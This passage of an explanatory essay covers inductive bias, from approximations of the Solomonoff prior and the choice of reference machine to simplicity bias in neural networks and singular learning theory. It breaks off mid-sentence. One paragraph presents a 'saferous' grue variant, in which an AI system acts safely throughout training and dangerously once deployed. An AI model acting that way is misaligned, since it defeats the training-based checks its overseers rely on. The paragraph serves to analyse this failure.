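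The Solomonoff prior escapes this because it isn't computable, although a computer can approximate its weights. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds the weight of each one whose output begins with $x$. These estimates can only rise towards the true weight. But a prediction is the ratio of two such weights, and the ratio of two rising numbers can rise or fall. Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can approach the predictions steadily from below. More computing time eventually brings the estimate close to the right value, but the next estimate may be worse than the last.

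In practice, somebody has to stop the calculation and predict. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no computable rule does, nobody can follow the method. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. A more powerful kind of computer doesn't help, because versions of the same argument work at every level of computing power.

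Neth uses Putnam's result to set up a dilemma for defenders of the Solomonoff prior. They answer the objection that the prior depends on the machine by saying that all Solomonoff priors converge, and the objection that nobody can compute it by saying that we can approximate it. But computable approximations need not converge. Each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones, so they can fail the Blackwell–Dubins condition. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that a learner whose prior fails the condition relative to another learner's must give positive probability to *polarization*, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

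For example, one learner might treat every bit as the toss of a fair coin, while another gives half its prior weight to the fair coin and half to the hypothesis that every bit is zero. If both see only zeros, the second learner becomes almost certain that the zeros will never stop, while the first always gives this a probability of zero.

A defender could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth replies that this restriction would be a substantive assumption about the world, which the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid. A defender could also say that the uncomputable prior is the learner's real belief and the approximation is just a tool for reporting it. But it is hard to see how a physical system could have a belief that affects nothing it computes.

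Approximations still have some value despite the dilemma. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a predictor that runs all programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time, and can compete with every program that is both short and fast. The extra running time grows exponentially with a program's length, so a 30-bit program takes about a billion times as long as it would alone. This guarantee is limited, and which programs count as short still depends on the machine. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable method, someone can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Describing a learning system as such an approximation therefore gives almost no information about which rules it favors.

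### Is any machine natural?

If data can't remove the dependence on the machine, we could look for a right machine to start from, but size alone doesn't identify one. Yurii Rogozhin found a universal Turing machine with four internal states and six symbols, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found one with six states and four symbols. Each has room for 24 instructions, so they tie on that count. Other ways of counting would break the tie, but then the choice of machine depends on the choice of count. Very small machines also rely on elaborate input encodings, so programs for ordinary tasks can be long.

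Another proposal is to call a machine natural if some agreed reference machine can run its programs using a short translator. But the machine that predicts ones after ten zeros passes this test. The test also requires an agreed reference machine, which is what we were looking for.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tries to avoid this circle by ranking machines according to how easily other machines can emulate them. The idea is that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. For example, the machine with a million random bits wired in can emulate an ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary one must read about a million bits to emulate it. As a machine reads random bits, the machine it is emulating changes, which produces a random walk over machines. If these two were the only machines, the walk would spend all but about one part in $2^{999{,}999}$ of its time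 at the ordinary one.

If a random walk over all universal machines also settled into stable long-run frequencies, those frequencies would not depend on where the walk started. They could then serve as weights for averaging the machines' priors into a single prior that was not tied to any particular machine.

Müller proves that the walk does not settle. The proof constructs a chain of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3,\dots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never leaving is

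$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\cdots\approx 0.29.$$

A walk that enters the chain may therefore drift along it forever, and in the long run the probability of being at any given machine goes to zero. Some smaller sets of machines have stable frequencies. In Müller's example, a code word resets every machine in the set to the same starting machine, but someone has to pick both the code word and the starting machine.

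The failure has a deeper cause. Applying the same one-to-one relabeling of output strings to every machine doesn't change the pattern of emulation, provided a computer can carry out and undo the relabeling. If machine $A$ turns into machine $B$ after reading certain bits, the relabeled $A$ turns into the relabeled $B$ after reading the same bits. A ranking based on emulation therefore can't distinguish the original machines from the relabeled ones.

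One such relabeling flips every bit after the tenth. It turns twenty zeros into ten zeros followed by ten ones, and vice versa, so it is a binary version of swapping green and grue. If a set of machines has stable frequencies and includes the flipped version of each member, both strings get exactly the same probability. If it doesn't include them, the set of flipped machines is an equally good candidate, and it reverses any preference between the strings.

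Müller believes that every attempt to remove the dependence will meet this problem, because there are always several ways to encode the things we care about as strings. For example, a description of a gas might list the positions of the molecules before or after their velocities. This seems right for methods that use only formal relations between machines, but it is less clear for a method that appeals to physical facts.

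Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, makes such an appeal by taking the universe itself as the reference machine, so that nobody has to choose a programming language. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it, and a device of volume $V$ gets a prior weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda V}$.

People still have to choose the measure, the value of $\lambda$ and the encoding. Özkural proposes six other measures, based on energy or on energy multiplied by time, which count what it takes to run the device, to build it, or both. A compact device might need a lot of energy, so the measures need not agree. Özkural suggests setting $\lambda$ to 1 but adds that a smaller value may be preferable for physical reasons. Halving $\lambda$ would reduce a 10,000-to-1 preference for one device over another to 100 to 1. The devices in the paper's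 main illustration emit photons whose frequencies stand for letters, and someone has to decide which frequency stands for which letter, so Müller's relabeling applies here too.

The proposal also relies on knowing physics. Özkural acknowledges that science has no complete description of how the universe computes at its lowest level. Physicists learned what they do know from data, using some inductive bias, so that knowledge can't be where learning starts. A description in terms of elementary physics is also a poor starting point for predicting, say, house prices. Özkural reports that Solomonoff found an objective reference device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. Özkural recommends adding such information separately, as a memory bank.

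### Starting from what the learner has

Ebtekar and colleagues focus on the information a learner already has. They count information as accessible to a learner if a short string is enough to point to it. Someone who doesn't know *Hamlet* needs the full text. Someone with the right software needs only a compressed file, someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only its name. A learner's information vantage point is all the information accessible to it.

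In the formal version, a universal machine reads a program from one tape and the learner's existing information $q$ from another, called the oracle. This oracle is like a hard disk or a saved copy of the web, whereas an oracle in computer science often answers questions that no computer could. The prior $M^q(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$ when random bits fill the program tape and $q$ stays fixed. If the oracle contains a Python interpreter, a program written in Python can point to it instead of including one, so the choice of the underlying machine matters much less.

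Their main result, Theorem 3, compares this learner with any rival predictor. Let $p$ be the rival's code, and let $I$ be the number of bits by which the learner's total loss on the data would fall if it could also read $p$. With $p$ in hand, the learner could simply run the rival, so its loss would be at most the rival's loss plus a constant. Without $p$, its loss is higher by $I$. Therefore

$$\text{loss of } M^q \;\le\; \text{loss of the rival} + I + \text{constant}.$$

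So a rival can win by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks, such as next year's sports results. A second theorem shows that a short program can't reliably produce such a rival, even using random bits, because the useful information in the program's output is, on average, at most the program's length plus a constant. Roughly, the learner couldn't easily have built anything that would have done much better.

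This improves on the ordinary regret bound, which depends on the length of the rival's code. A rival might contain millions of random bits unrelated to the data, and the ordinary bound would include all of them in the rival's possible advantage.

But the theorem holds at every vantage point, so a learner whose oracle makes "grue" easy to reach has the same guarantee as one whose oracle makes "green" easy to reach. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a finite oracle can be built into the machine, which makes their method ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine. They accept that the prior is relative and give a reason for using one machine rather than another. Their reason is better than an appeal to naturalness because what information a learner has is a factual question.

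They apply this to the functions on nineteen numbers. People can easily write a program that settles on $f_1(x)=x$ after seeing only $f(4)=4$. A program that settled on $f_2$ that early would need the other observations written into it. That is a fair account of why $f_2$ looks contrived to us, though it would not look contrived to a learner whose oracle already contained its formula.

The arrangement of the information also matters. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book. The library is useless because directions to a particular book are about as long as the book itself. But if the librarians happen to have placed *Hamlet* on an altar, the directions to it are short. Two learners could have exactly the same books, and so know the same facts, but have different priors because they have different books on the altar.

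It also matters whether past observations are treated as data or as existing information. A learner that has watched a long run of zeros can treat them as the start of the sequence it is predicting, or it can store them in the oracle and start afresh. In the first case, the probability of a one goes to zero as the run gets longer, while in the second it never falls below some fixed positive level. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the first approach is for keeping total loss over a lifetime low, and the second is for keeping loss low in each new episode.

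The guarantee has the same timing problem as the simpler regret bound, and it covers only log loss. If a learner must commit to a single answer and is scored by its number of mistakes, Putnam's construction can make it wrong every time on a sequence where "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences arise naturally, which seems reasonable, since nobody could compute them.

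Ambiguous training data are a more ordinary case, and Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of grue for AI safety. It relies on some condition that holds throughout a system's training but not when people use the system. A response is "saferous" if it is safe and given while the condition holds, or dangerous and given when it doesn't. Every safe response in training is therefore also saferous, so nobody can tell from the training data which kind the system has learned to give.

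Their framework does offer a way to diagnose such cases. Image classifiers, for example, sometimes tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. Developers need to improve the algorithm if an ideal learner with the same information would avoid this mistake, and to supply more information if it would not. The distinction is useful, although nobody can run the ideal learner to find out which case applies.

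### Kinds in nature

Goodman's own solution to his riddle also depended on history. He thought we should make predictions with "green" because people had so often done so before, and he called such words entrenched. Other philosophers wanted a reason that did not depend on human habits.

W. V. Quine looked for a justification in *Natural Kinds* (1969). Two green emeralds are more alike than a green emerald and a blue one that are both grue, and people are born with a sense of similarity that reflects this. Quine explained the match by natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity led to bad predictions tended to die before they could reproduce. He knew he was using Darwin's theory, itself a product of induction, to support induction in general. This didn't trouble him, because he thought philosophy had no standpoint outside science from which to do better.

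However, as in the earlier example of evolving creatures, selection acts only on predictions whose outcomes have already occurred. Quine's explanation therefore works only if creatures that sorted things by grue, with $t$ still in the future, were rare to begin with. He also thought that color, though prominent in human perception, plays little part in fundamental science, so even "green" is a doubtful example of a natural kind.

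David Lewis proposed a more ambitious view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). On this view, a small number of properties are perfectly natural, and physics aims to discover them. Mass and charge are likely examples. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green is more natural than grue because its definition is shorter.

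If Lewis is right, there is a correct language for measuring description length, whether or not anyone knows it. That would answer the charge that simplicity is only a matter of convention. But it wouldn't help a learner much, because a learner has to find out which properties are natural and needs an inductive bias to do that. A definition of "dog" in terms of mass and charge would also be astronomically long, and nobody could tell whether it or the definition of some odd rival was a few bits shorter.

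The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a version that doesn't start from fundamental physics, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, summarize almost everything about it that affects distant things. Wentworth suggests that most physical systems are like this, that human concepts mostly correspond to such summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. Learners would then discover the reference language because the world makes it useful.

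The last part makes a testable prediction, and there is some evidence for it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) compared the internal representations of many neural networks by checking whether two networks place the same items close together. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on more tasks resembled one another more. Language models that were better at predicting text also organized captions more similarly to how vision networks organized the matching pictures, even though the language models had trained on text.

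That result is surprising if concepts are arbitrary. But the best match between language and vision scored only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The networks are also not independent of each other or of human concepts, because researchers train them with similar methods on data that people collected, and much of the text describes the world in human concepts.

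Different networks can also use the same patterns in data that people don't notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained network classified a dog as a cat, for example. They labeled the altered photograph "cat" and trained a new network on many such pictures. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The altered pictures must have contained patterns that really do go with being a cat, that both networks could use, and that people don't notice. This counts against the idea that useful summaries of the data will always be the human ones.

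Suppose, though, that the hypothesis is true and every capable learner ends up with the same human-like concepts. This would rule out hypotheses like grue that involve an arbitrary date. It would not help the classifier with the water birds, because water is as natural a kind as birds are. A network can represent both, and if they always appear together in its training photographs, having the right concepts doesn't determine which one it will use to label a duck standing in a field.

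## What prior does a neural network carry before training?

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, known as weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the errors on the training data. Nobody writes down a prior for this process, but researchers can measure something that plays the same part. They draw the weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat. The *network prior* of a function $f$ is the share of draws that produce it:

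$$P(f) = \Pr_\theta\,[\,f_\theta = f\,],$$

where $\theta$ is a random draw of all the weights and $f_\theta$ is the function they compute. The recipe is much like that of the Solomonoff prior, with random weights in place of random program bits and the network in place of the reference machine.

### Counting the functions of random networks

The measurement goes back to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018), which used a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are $2^7=128$ possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3\times10^{38}$. The network had two layers of 40 units between input and output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed *activation function*, in this case the ReLU,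 which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions turned up again and again. The probability of the $r$-th most common one was close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

This pattern is known as Zipf's law. Under it, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws, and the million most common, a tiny fraction of the $2^{128}$ possible functions, account for about 16%. Nobody can check the formula for functions too rare to appear in the sample, so applying it to all $2^{128}$ is an extrapolation.

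The common functions were also simple by a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind many file compressors. The measure reads the 128 output bits in order and counts how many new patterns turn up along the way, so a constant function scores very low and a random-looking one scores high. The probabilities stayed under a bound of the form

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is the Lempel–Ziv measure and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. Earlier work had derived bounds like this for random inputs to a wide class of simple maps. The derivation does not prove that a map has any bias, only what a bias would look like if there is one, so the measurement was necessary.

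### What happens when the bias gets weaker

A network that favors simple functions and generalizes well might generalize well for some other reason. Testing this means changing the bias and seeing whether generalization changes too. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the bias by using a different activation function, tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers of 40 units, and drew the weights from a bell curve with an adjustable width, $\sigma_w$. In deep tanh networks with a large $\sigma_w$, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Physicists call this regime chaotic, and the simplicity bias is weaker in it. ReLU networks hardly respond to $\sigma_w$.

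They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks with $\sigma_w=1$ generalized much better than networks with $\sigma_w=8$. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance, as follows from the counting argument in the first section. The function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target with $\sigma_w=1$ and more complex than the target with $\sigma_w=8$.

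Even the $\sigma_w=8$ network has an enormous simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But there are so many complex functions that together they still get most of the probability. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability instead falls as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total at level $K$ grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so functions with $K=120$ have about a million times the total probability of functions with $K=20$. In the experiments, the total was nearly flat across complexity levels for $\sigma_w=1$ and heavily concentrated on complex functions for $\sigma_w=8$.

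Another test discarded any function above a complexity cap. The random learner's error grew steadily as the cap rose above the complexity of the target. Raising the cap made little difference for the $\sigma_w=1$ network, since it hardly ever found the complex functions that a lower cap would have excluded.

Mingard and colleagues then tested whether Bayes' rule, applied to the network's prior, predicts what training finds. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. If it is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, it has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. At each level of complexity, the researchers averaged this likelihood over the five most accurate functions and multiplied the average by the level's prior weight. The result closely matched how often training ended at each level, for different targets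 and amounts of data, even though the calculation used no information about the training method.

The image tests were less direct, because the networks were too big for anyone to calculate the likelihoods. The team trained networks with 200 units in each hidden layer on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Generalization got worse as $\sigma_w$ or the number of layers rose. For the digits, the team also estimated the complexity of random networks from how densely the boundaries between categories are packed, and found that a larger $\sigma_w$ made complex functions much more probable. When the team replaced a quarter or half of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage. These results all fit the explanation from the small case, but the argument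 that it applies here rests on that resemblance.

### The bias belongs to the design

A bias toward simple functions does not follow merely from being a neural network. Suppose we pick a random list of 128 bits and flip the seven-input network's output on every input where the list has a 1. The new network can compute just as many functions, and its probabilities follow exactly the same Zipf curve, but each function has swapped probabilities with its flipped version. The constant function now has the probability that the random list had, and vice versa, so the most common functions look like noise. This is the network counterpart of the "gruesome" reference machine. It demonstrates that the curve measures only how unequal the probabilities are and does not show which functions are most probable.

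Less contrived designs can also lose the bias. In a supplement to their study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues prove that chaotic tanh networks approach a uniform prior over functions as the number of layers goes to infinity. The perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, is at the other extreme. They cite a proof that, if nothing is added to that sum, random weights make every possible number of 1s among the outputs equally likely. Laplace's prior likewise gave equal weight to every possible number of successes, and the perceptron favors lopsided functions for the same reason that his prior favored long runs.

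Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic study of how a network's design affects its prior, in *Neural Redshift*. They evaluated random two-input networks on a grid of points and viewed the outputs as grayscale pictures. They scored each picture by how rapidly the shade varies across it, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by how much Lempel–Ziv compression shrinks it. The three scores agreed closely.

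Random ReLU networks gave smooth, simple pictures whatever the number of layers or the size of the weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose sharply with both. Other parts of the design also mattered:

| Part of the network | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| Residual connections (each layer's input is added to its output) | Among the lowest levels for every activation function |
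| Layer normalization (rescales the values inside a layer) | Size of the weights stops mattering |
| Multiplying internal values together, as attention does | Higher, especially with many layers |
| More units per layer | None |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation. Its pictures looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless.

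Trained networks showed the same preferences. In one test, networks had to add several whole numbers from 0 to 15, divide the sum by 10, 7 or 4, and report whether the remainder was small. With a smaller divisor, the right answer switches more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalized only on the easiest. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three after the researchers tuned the scale of the values inside them. Others failed at every setting, so matching the complexity of the target helps but is not enough.

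Teney and colleagues tested whether networks learn simple functions only because training stays close to where it starts. They started a simplicity-biased design from weights that computed a complex function. Training still did not lead to complex solutions, which suggests that the preference for simplicity comes from the layout of the whole weight space rather than the starting point.

The same seems to hold for transformers, the design behind language models. Teney and colleagues had untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each generate 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The output was fairly repetitive. How repetitive it was depended on the activation function, and the functions ranked in roughly the same order as they did for the small networks. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes another bias in random transformers, which is that each one tends to put its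 largest internal values in the same few positions whatever the input. It reports that a weak trace of this pattern survives training.

The simplicity bias of today's ReLU networks suits some tasks and not others. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for the activation function that generalized best. For image classification, it found something almost identical to ReLU and a smooth variant of it. On several other tasks, it found functions that biased networks toward more complex solutions and did better.

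When developers train a language model in stages, only the first stage starts from random weights, so the random-weight prior describes only the start of that stage. Later stages start from weights that earlier training has already changed. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) draws on earlier results in which the same design had very different inductive biases because prior training on related tasks had given it different initial weights.

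### Why small solutions take up so much room

A recent theorem helps explain where the bias comes from. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study what they call the dumbest possible learner, which chooses uniformly at random among all the weights, within some range, that fit the training data. No one could run this learner on a large network, but it has no optimizer, so any bias it shows can't come from one.

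Suppose a small ReLU network, with $w$ units in each of $d$ layers, already explains the data. A large network, with $W$ units in each of $D$ layers, can implement the same solution using only $w$ units per layer. Those units need the right incoming weights, including weights near zero from all the idle units, which constrains about $wW$ weights per layer. The idle units can have any incoming weights, because their outputs have almost no effect. So out of roughly $W^2$ weights per layer, all but about $wW$ are free, and a huge region of weight space implements the small solution.

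From this, Madhow and Wang prove that with $n$ training examples the random learner's error rate is, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The large network has about $W^2D$ weights. If $W=1000$, $w=10$ and $d=3$, then $wdWD$ is only 3% of that number. The bound automatically adapts to the smallest network that explains the data, although the learner makes no effort to look for it. Weaker versions of the result still hold when an adversary has corrupted some of the labels and the learner has to fit those too.

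"Small" here means that few units can do the job, which is not the same as having a short program.

### Does training follow the prior?

In practice, developers use gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small random batch of examples at a time. Does SGD end up where random sampling would?

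The case for yes starts with an earlier study, summarized by Mingard and colleagues, that compared how often SGD found particular functions with how often a Bayesian learner using the network's prior would find them. The two sets of probabilities were close for several network designs, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. However, the Bayesian probabilities relied on a calculation for infinitely wide networks, and real networks are finite.

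*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two later studies that seemed to contradict each other. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fit the training data, and found that these networks generalized worse than ones trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular physics to estimate the volumes of different regions of weight space. In many of their examples, the typical set of weights that fit the data generalized as well as weights found by SGD, or better. But Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because the time needed to draw a network that fits grows very quickly with more, while Yang and colleagues used far larger training sets.

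To cover the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. They explored these with a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They calculated how many networks have each combination from how strongly the walk had to be corrected to avoid it. Some runs took more than three weeks. For the basic network on handwritten digits, the table shows the test accuracy of the typical random network that fits the training data and of gradient descent. The last column is the random network's error rate divided by gradient descent's.

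| Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |

Averaged over three networks and two datasets, gradient descent's lead falls from 27 percentage points with 30 images to 11 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the network's design becomes the main factor as data accumulate.

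This conclusion depends on how one measures the lead. Both methods improve with more data, which leaves less room for a gap in percentage points. Measured by error rates, gradient descent's advantage on the digits grew for all three networks between 30 and 600 images, and it shrank only on the pictures of clothing. So it isn't clear that the optimizer's contribution fades. The table does show that the prior already contributes a lot. With ten categories, a uniform choice among all functions that fit would score 10% on new images, while random weights reach 75%.

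In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues give further evidence that the optimizer matters. They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 many times, changing only the scale of its initial random weights. With plain SGD and a low learning rate (small steps), every version got at least 99.5% of the training images right, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest scale to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the spread. With Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the spread was only 4.3 points. A well-tuned version of SGD, with larger steps and a penalty on large weights, reduced the spread to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy.

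Das and colleagues conclude that a trained network's inductive bias is the prior of its design, filtered by training. That seems right, but they tested only one feature of the starting point, the overall scale of the weights. Even if the initial scale no longer affects a network after training, the network may still have the biases that come with ReLUs and residual connections.

Penalizing large weights can itself favor simplicity. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) studies a network with discrete weights whose possible settings correspond exactly to logical formulas made of conditions joined by "or". The size of the smallest weights that compute a function corresponds to the length of its shortest formula. Random weights already favor short formulas. Penalizing large weights strengthens this preference and improves generalization.

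### The learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory that makes the idea of "room in weight space" precise, called singular learning theory. Start from a solution, a setting of the weights that fits well, and ask how much of the surrounding weight space fits almost as well. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume, and apart from logarithmic factors

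$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient.

Take a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$. If the loss near the solution grows as $a^2+b^2$, the weights with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disk with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If $b$ has no effect on the loss, they form a strip of width $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. Making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller shrinks the disk's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's width by only a factor of 10. A weight in which the loss grows quadratically adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, and one that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A weight can also add an amount between 0 and 1/2. If the loss grows as $a^4$ and $b$ has no effect, then $\lambda=1/4$.

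For a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples, the posterior weight of the region around a solution with average loss $L$ is roughly proportional to

$$e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}.$$

Fit matters most, since its effect grows exponentially with $n$. But between two regions that fit equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ becomes more probable relative to the other as data come in. If the values of $\lambda$ are 1/2 and 1, going from 100 examples to 10,000 multiplies the odds in favor of the first region by 10.

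The first section compared two exact functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and more data of the same kind never changed the odds between them. The odds between regions of weight space can change, because each region also contains many slightly different functions. Additional data rule out more of the neighbors of a solution with a large $\lambda$ than of one with a small $\lambda$.

Under some conditions, training can even favor functions that occupy more volume in weight space over functions that fit the data better. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) analyzes Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with constant random noise. This process spends more time near functions that barely change when the weights move. In a ReLU network with no penalty on large weights, it eventually drifts to the function that always outputs zero, even if other functions fit the data far better. The paper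 calls this "neural heat death". Ordinary training stops long before that, but the example shows that favoring high-volume solutions does not always lead to good ones.

The learning coefficient is related to program length but is not the same thing. The quantity $\lambda\log_2 n$ is roughly the number of bits needed to state the weights as precisely as $n$ examples can determine them, or about 10 bits for each ordinary pinned weight with a million examples. But this is the length in one particular code, which uses as many bits for a weight of exactly 0.5 as for a weight with random digits. A program can also use a loop to repeat one step a thousand times. An ordinary feedforward network has separate weights for each repetition, all of which must be right, so a rule with a very short program can have a large learning coefficient.

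### Flat and sharp solutions

An older version of the same idea is that flat solutions, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, generalize better than sharp ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wu and colleagues used misleading extra data to produce networks whose error on new examples ranged from a few percent to nearly 100%. The error correlated closely with the sharpness of the solutions.

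In 2017, Dinh and colleagues raised a serious objection to explaining generalization by sharpness. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$, both positive, so that for positive inputs $x$ the output is $abx$. If the right output is $x$, the loss is proportional to $(ab-1)^2$. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=10$, $b=0.1$ compute the same function, but the steepest curvature of $(ab-1)^2$ is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Rescaling the weights this way makes a solution 50 times sharper without changing any prediction, so sharpness at a point can't determine how a network generalizes. The problem resembles the cube factory, where the answer depended on whether cubes were described by side length or volume.

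One reply is to measure regions of weight space instead of single points. The network prior adds up the probability of all the weight settings that compute a function, including every rescaled copy, so it assigns one number to the function. The learning coefficient also stays the same under smooth relabelings of the weights that have smooth inverses. These relabelings stretch small volumes by some finite factor, which changes the constant in front of $\epsilon^\lambda$ but not the exponent.

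The reply answers the objection as stated, but the network prior still depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn, and "uniform" means something different after relabeling. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried bell-shaped and flat distributions of several widths in ReLU networks and saw very little change. Changing the network's design can matter more. If the loss is $v^2$, so that a single weight $v$ has to be near zero, then $\lambda=1/2$. Replacing $v$ with $u^3$ turns the loss into $u^6$, which lowers $\lambda$ to 1/6 and makes values near zero much more likely. Adding a layer has a similar effect because it multiplies weights together.

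### What does simplicity bias explain?

Mingard and colleagues give the most ambitious reading of these results. They argue that the network prior falls with a function's complexity $K$ as $2^{-K}$, just fast enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. This resembles the Solomonoff prior. They suggest that the networks' bias must reflect something deep about the structure of nature, because networks succeed on so many scientific problems. Goldblum, Wilson and their colleagues take a similar view, and found that even language models with random weights assign higher probability to sequences of low complexity.

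Sterkenburg cites both groups as examples of researchers who use Solomonoff induction to explain deep learning. His objection that agreement with a popular compression method is not agreement with a universal standard of simplicity applies here. Mingard and colleagues reply that the result does not depend on Lempel–Ziv, since the probabilities also correlate with the length of the shortest logical expression for a function and with how often its output changes when one input bit flips. Valle Pérez and colleagues had reported the same, but added that the measures detect different regularities and that it was an open question which of them best captures regularity in the real world.

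The evidence favors Sterkenburg in cases where the measures of simplicity differ. Parity, the function that tells whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, can be computed with one short loop in any programming language. But when it is written as conditions joined by "or", as in Mingard's discrete network, parity on seven inputs needs 64 conditions, the most that any function of seven inputs requires. The remainder tasks on which ReLU networks failed also have very short programs. A learner with a bias towards short programs should find these rules easy. The experiments support the narrower but still strong and useful conclusion that common designs favor functions that vary slowly, compress well and need few units.

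*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that no theorem connects the simplicity of the single function that training finds with generalization. Classical learning theory does have theorems connecting simplicity with generalization, but they require the *class* of candidate functions to be simple. For example, suppose the candidates are the 361 straight lines from the first section, and we draw 100 examples at random. A line that is wrong on at least a tenth of the inputs fits all the examples with a probability of at most $0.9^{100}$. The chance that at least one such line fits them all is therefore at most $361\times0.9^{100}$, or about 1%. The proof uses only the number 361, so the same guarantee holds for the family of rigged-looking cubics. Modern networks can compute so many functions that guarantees of this kind become uninformative,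 and new explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the function that training finds.

There is a theorem that covers networks, and Valle Pérez and colleagues build on it, but it supports the criticism more than it answers it. Suppose a learner samples from the functions that fit $m$ training examples, in proportion to their prior. Let $P(U)$ be the total prior weight of those functions, which is the chance that a network with random weights fits the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's average error rate $\epsilon$ on new examples satisfies

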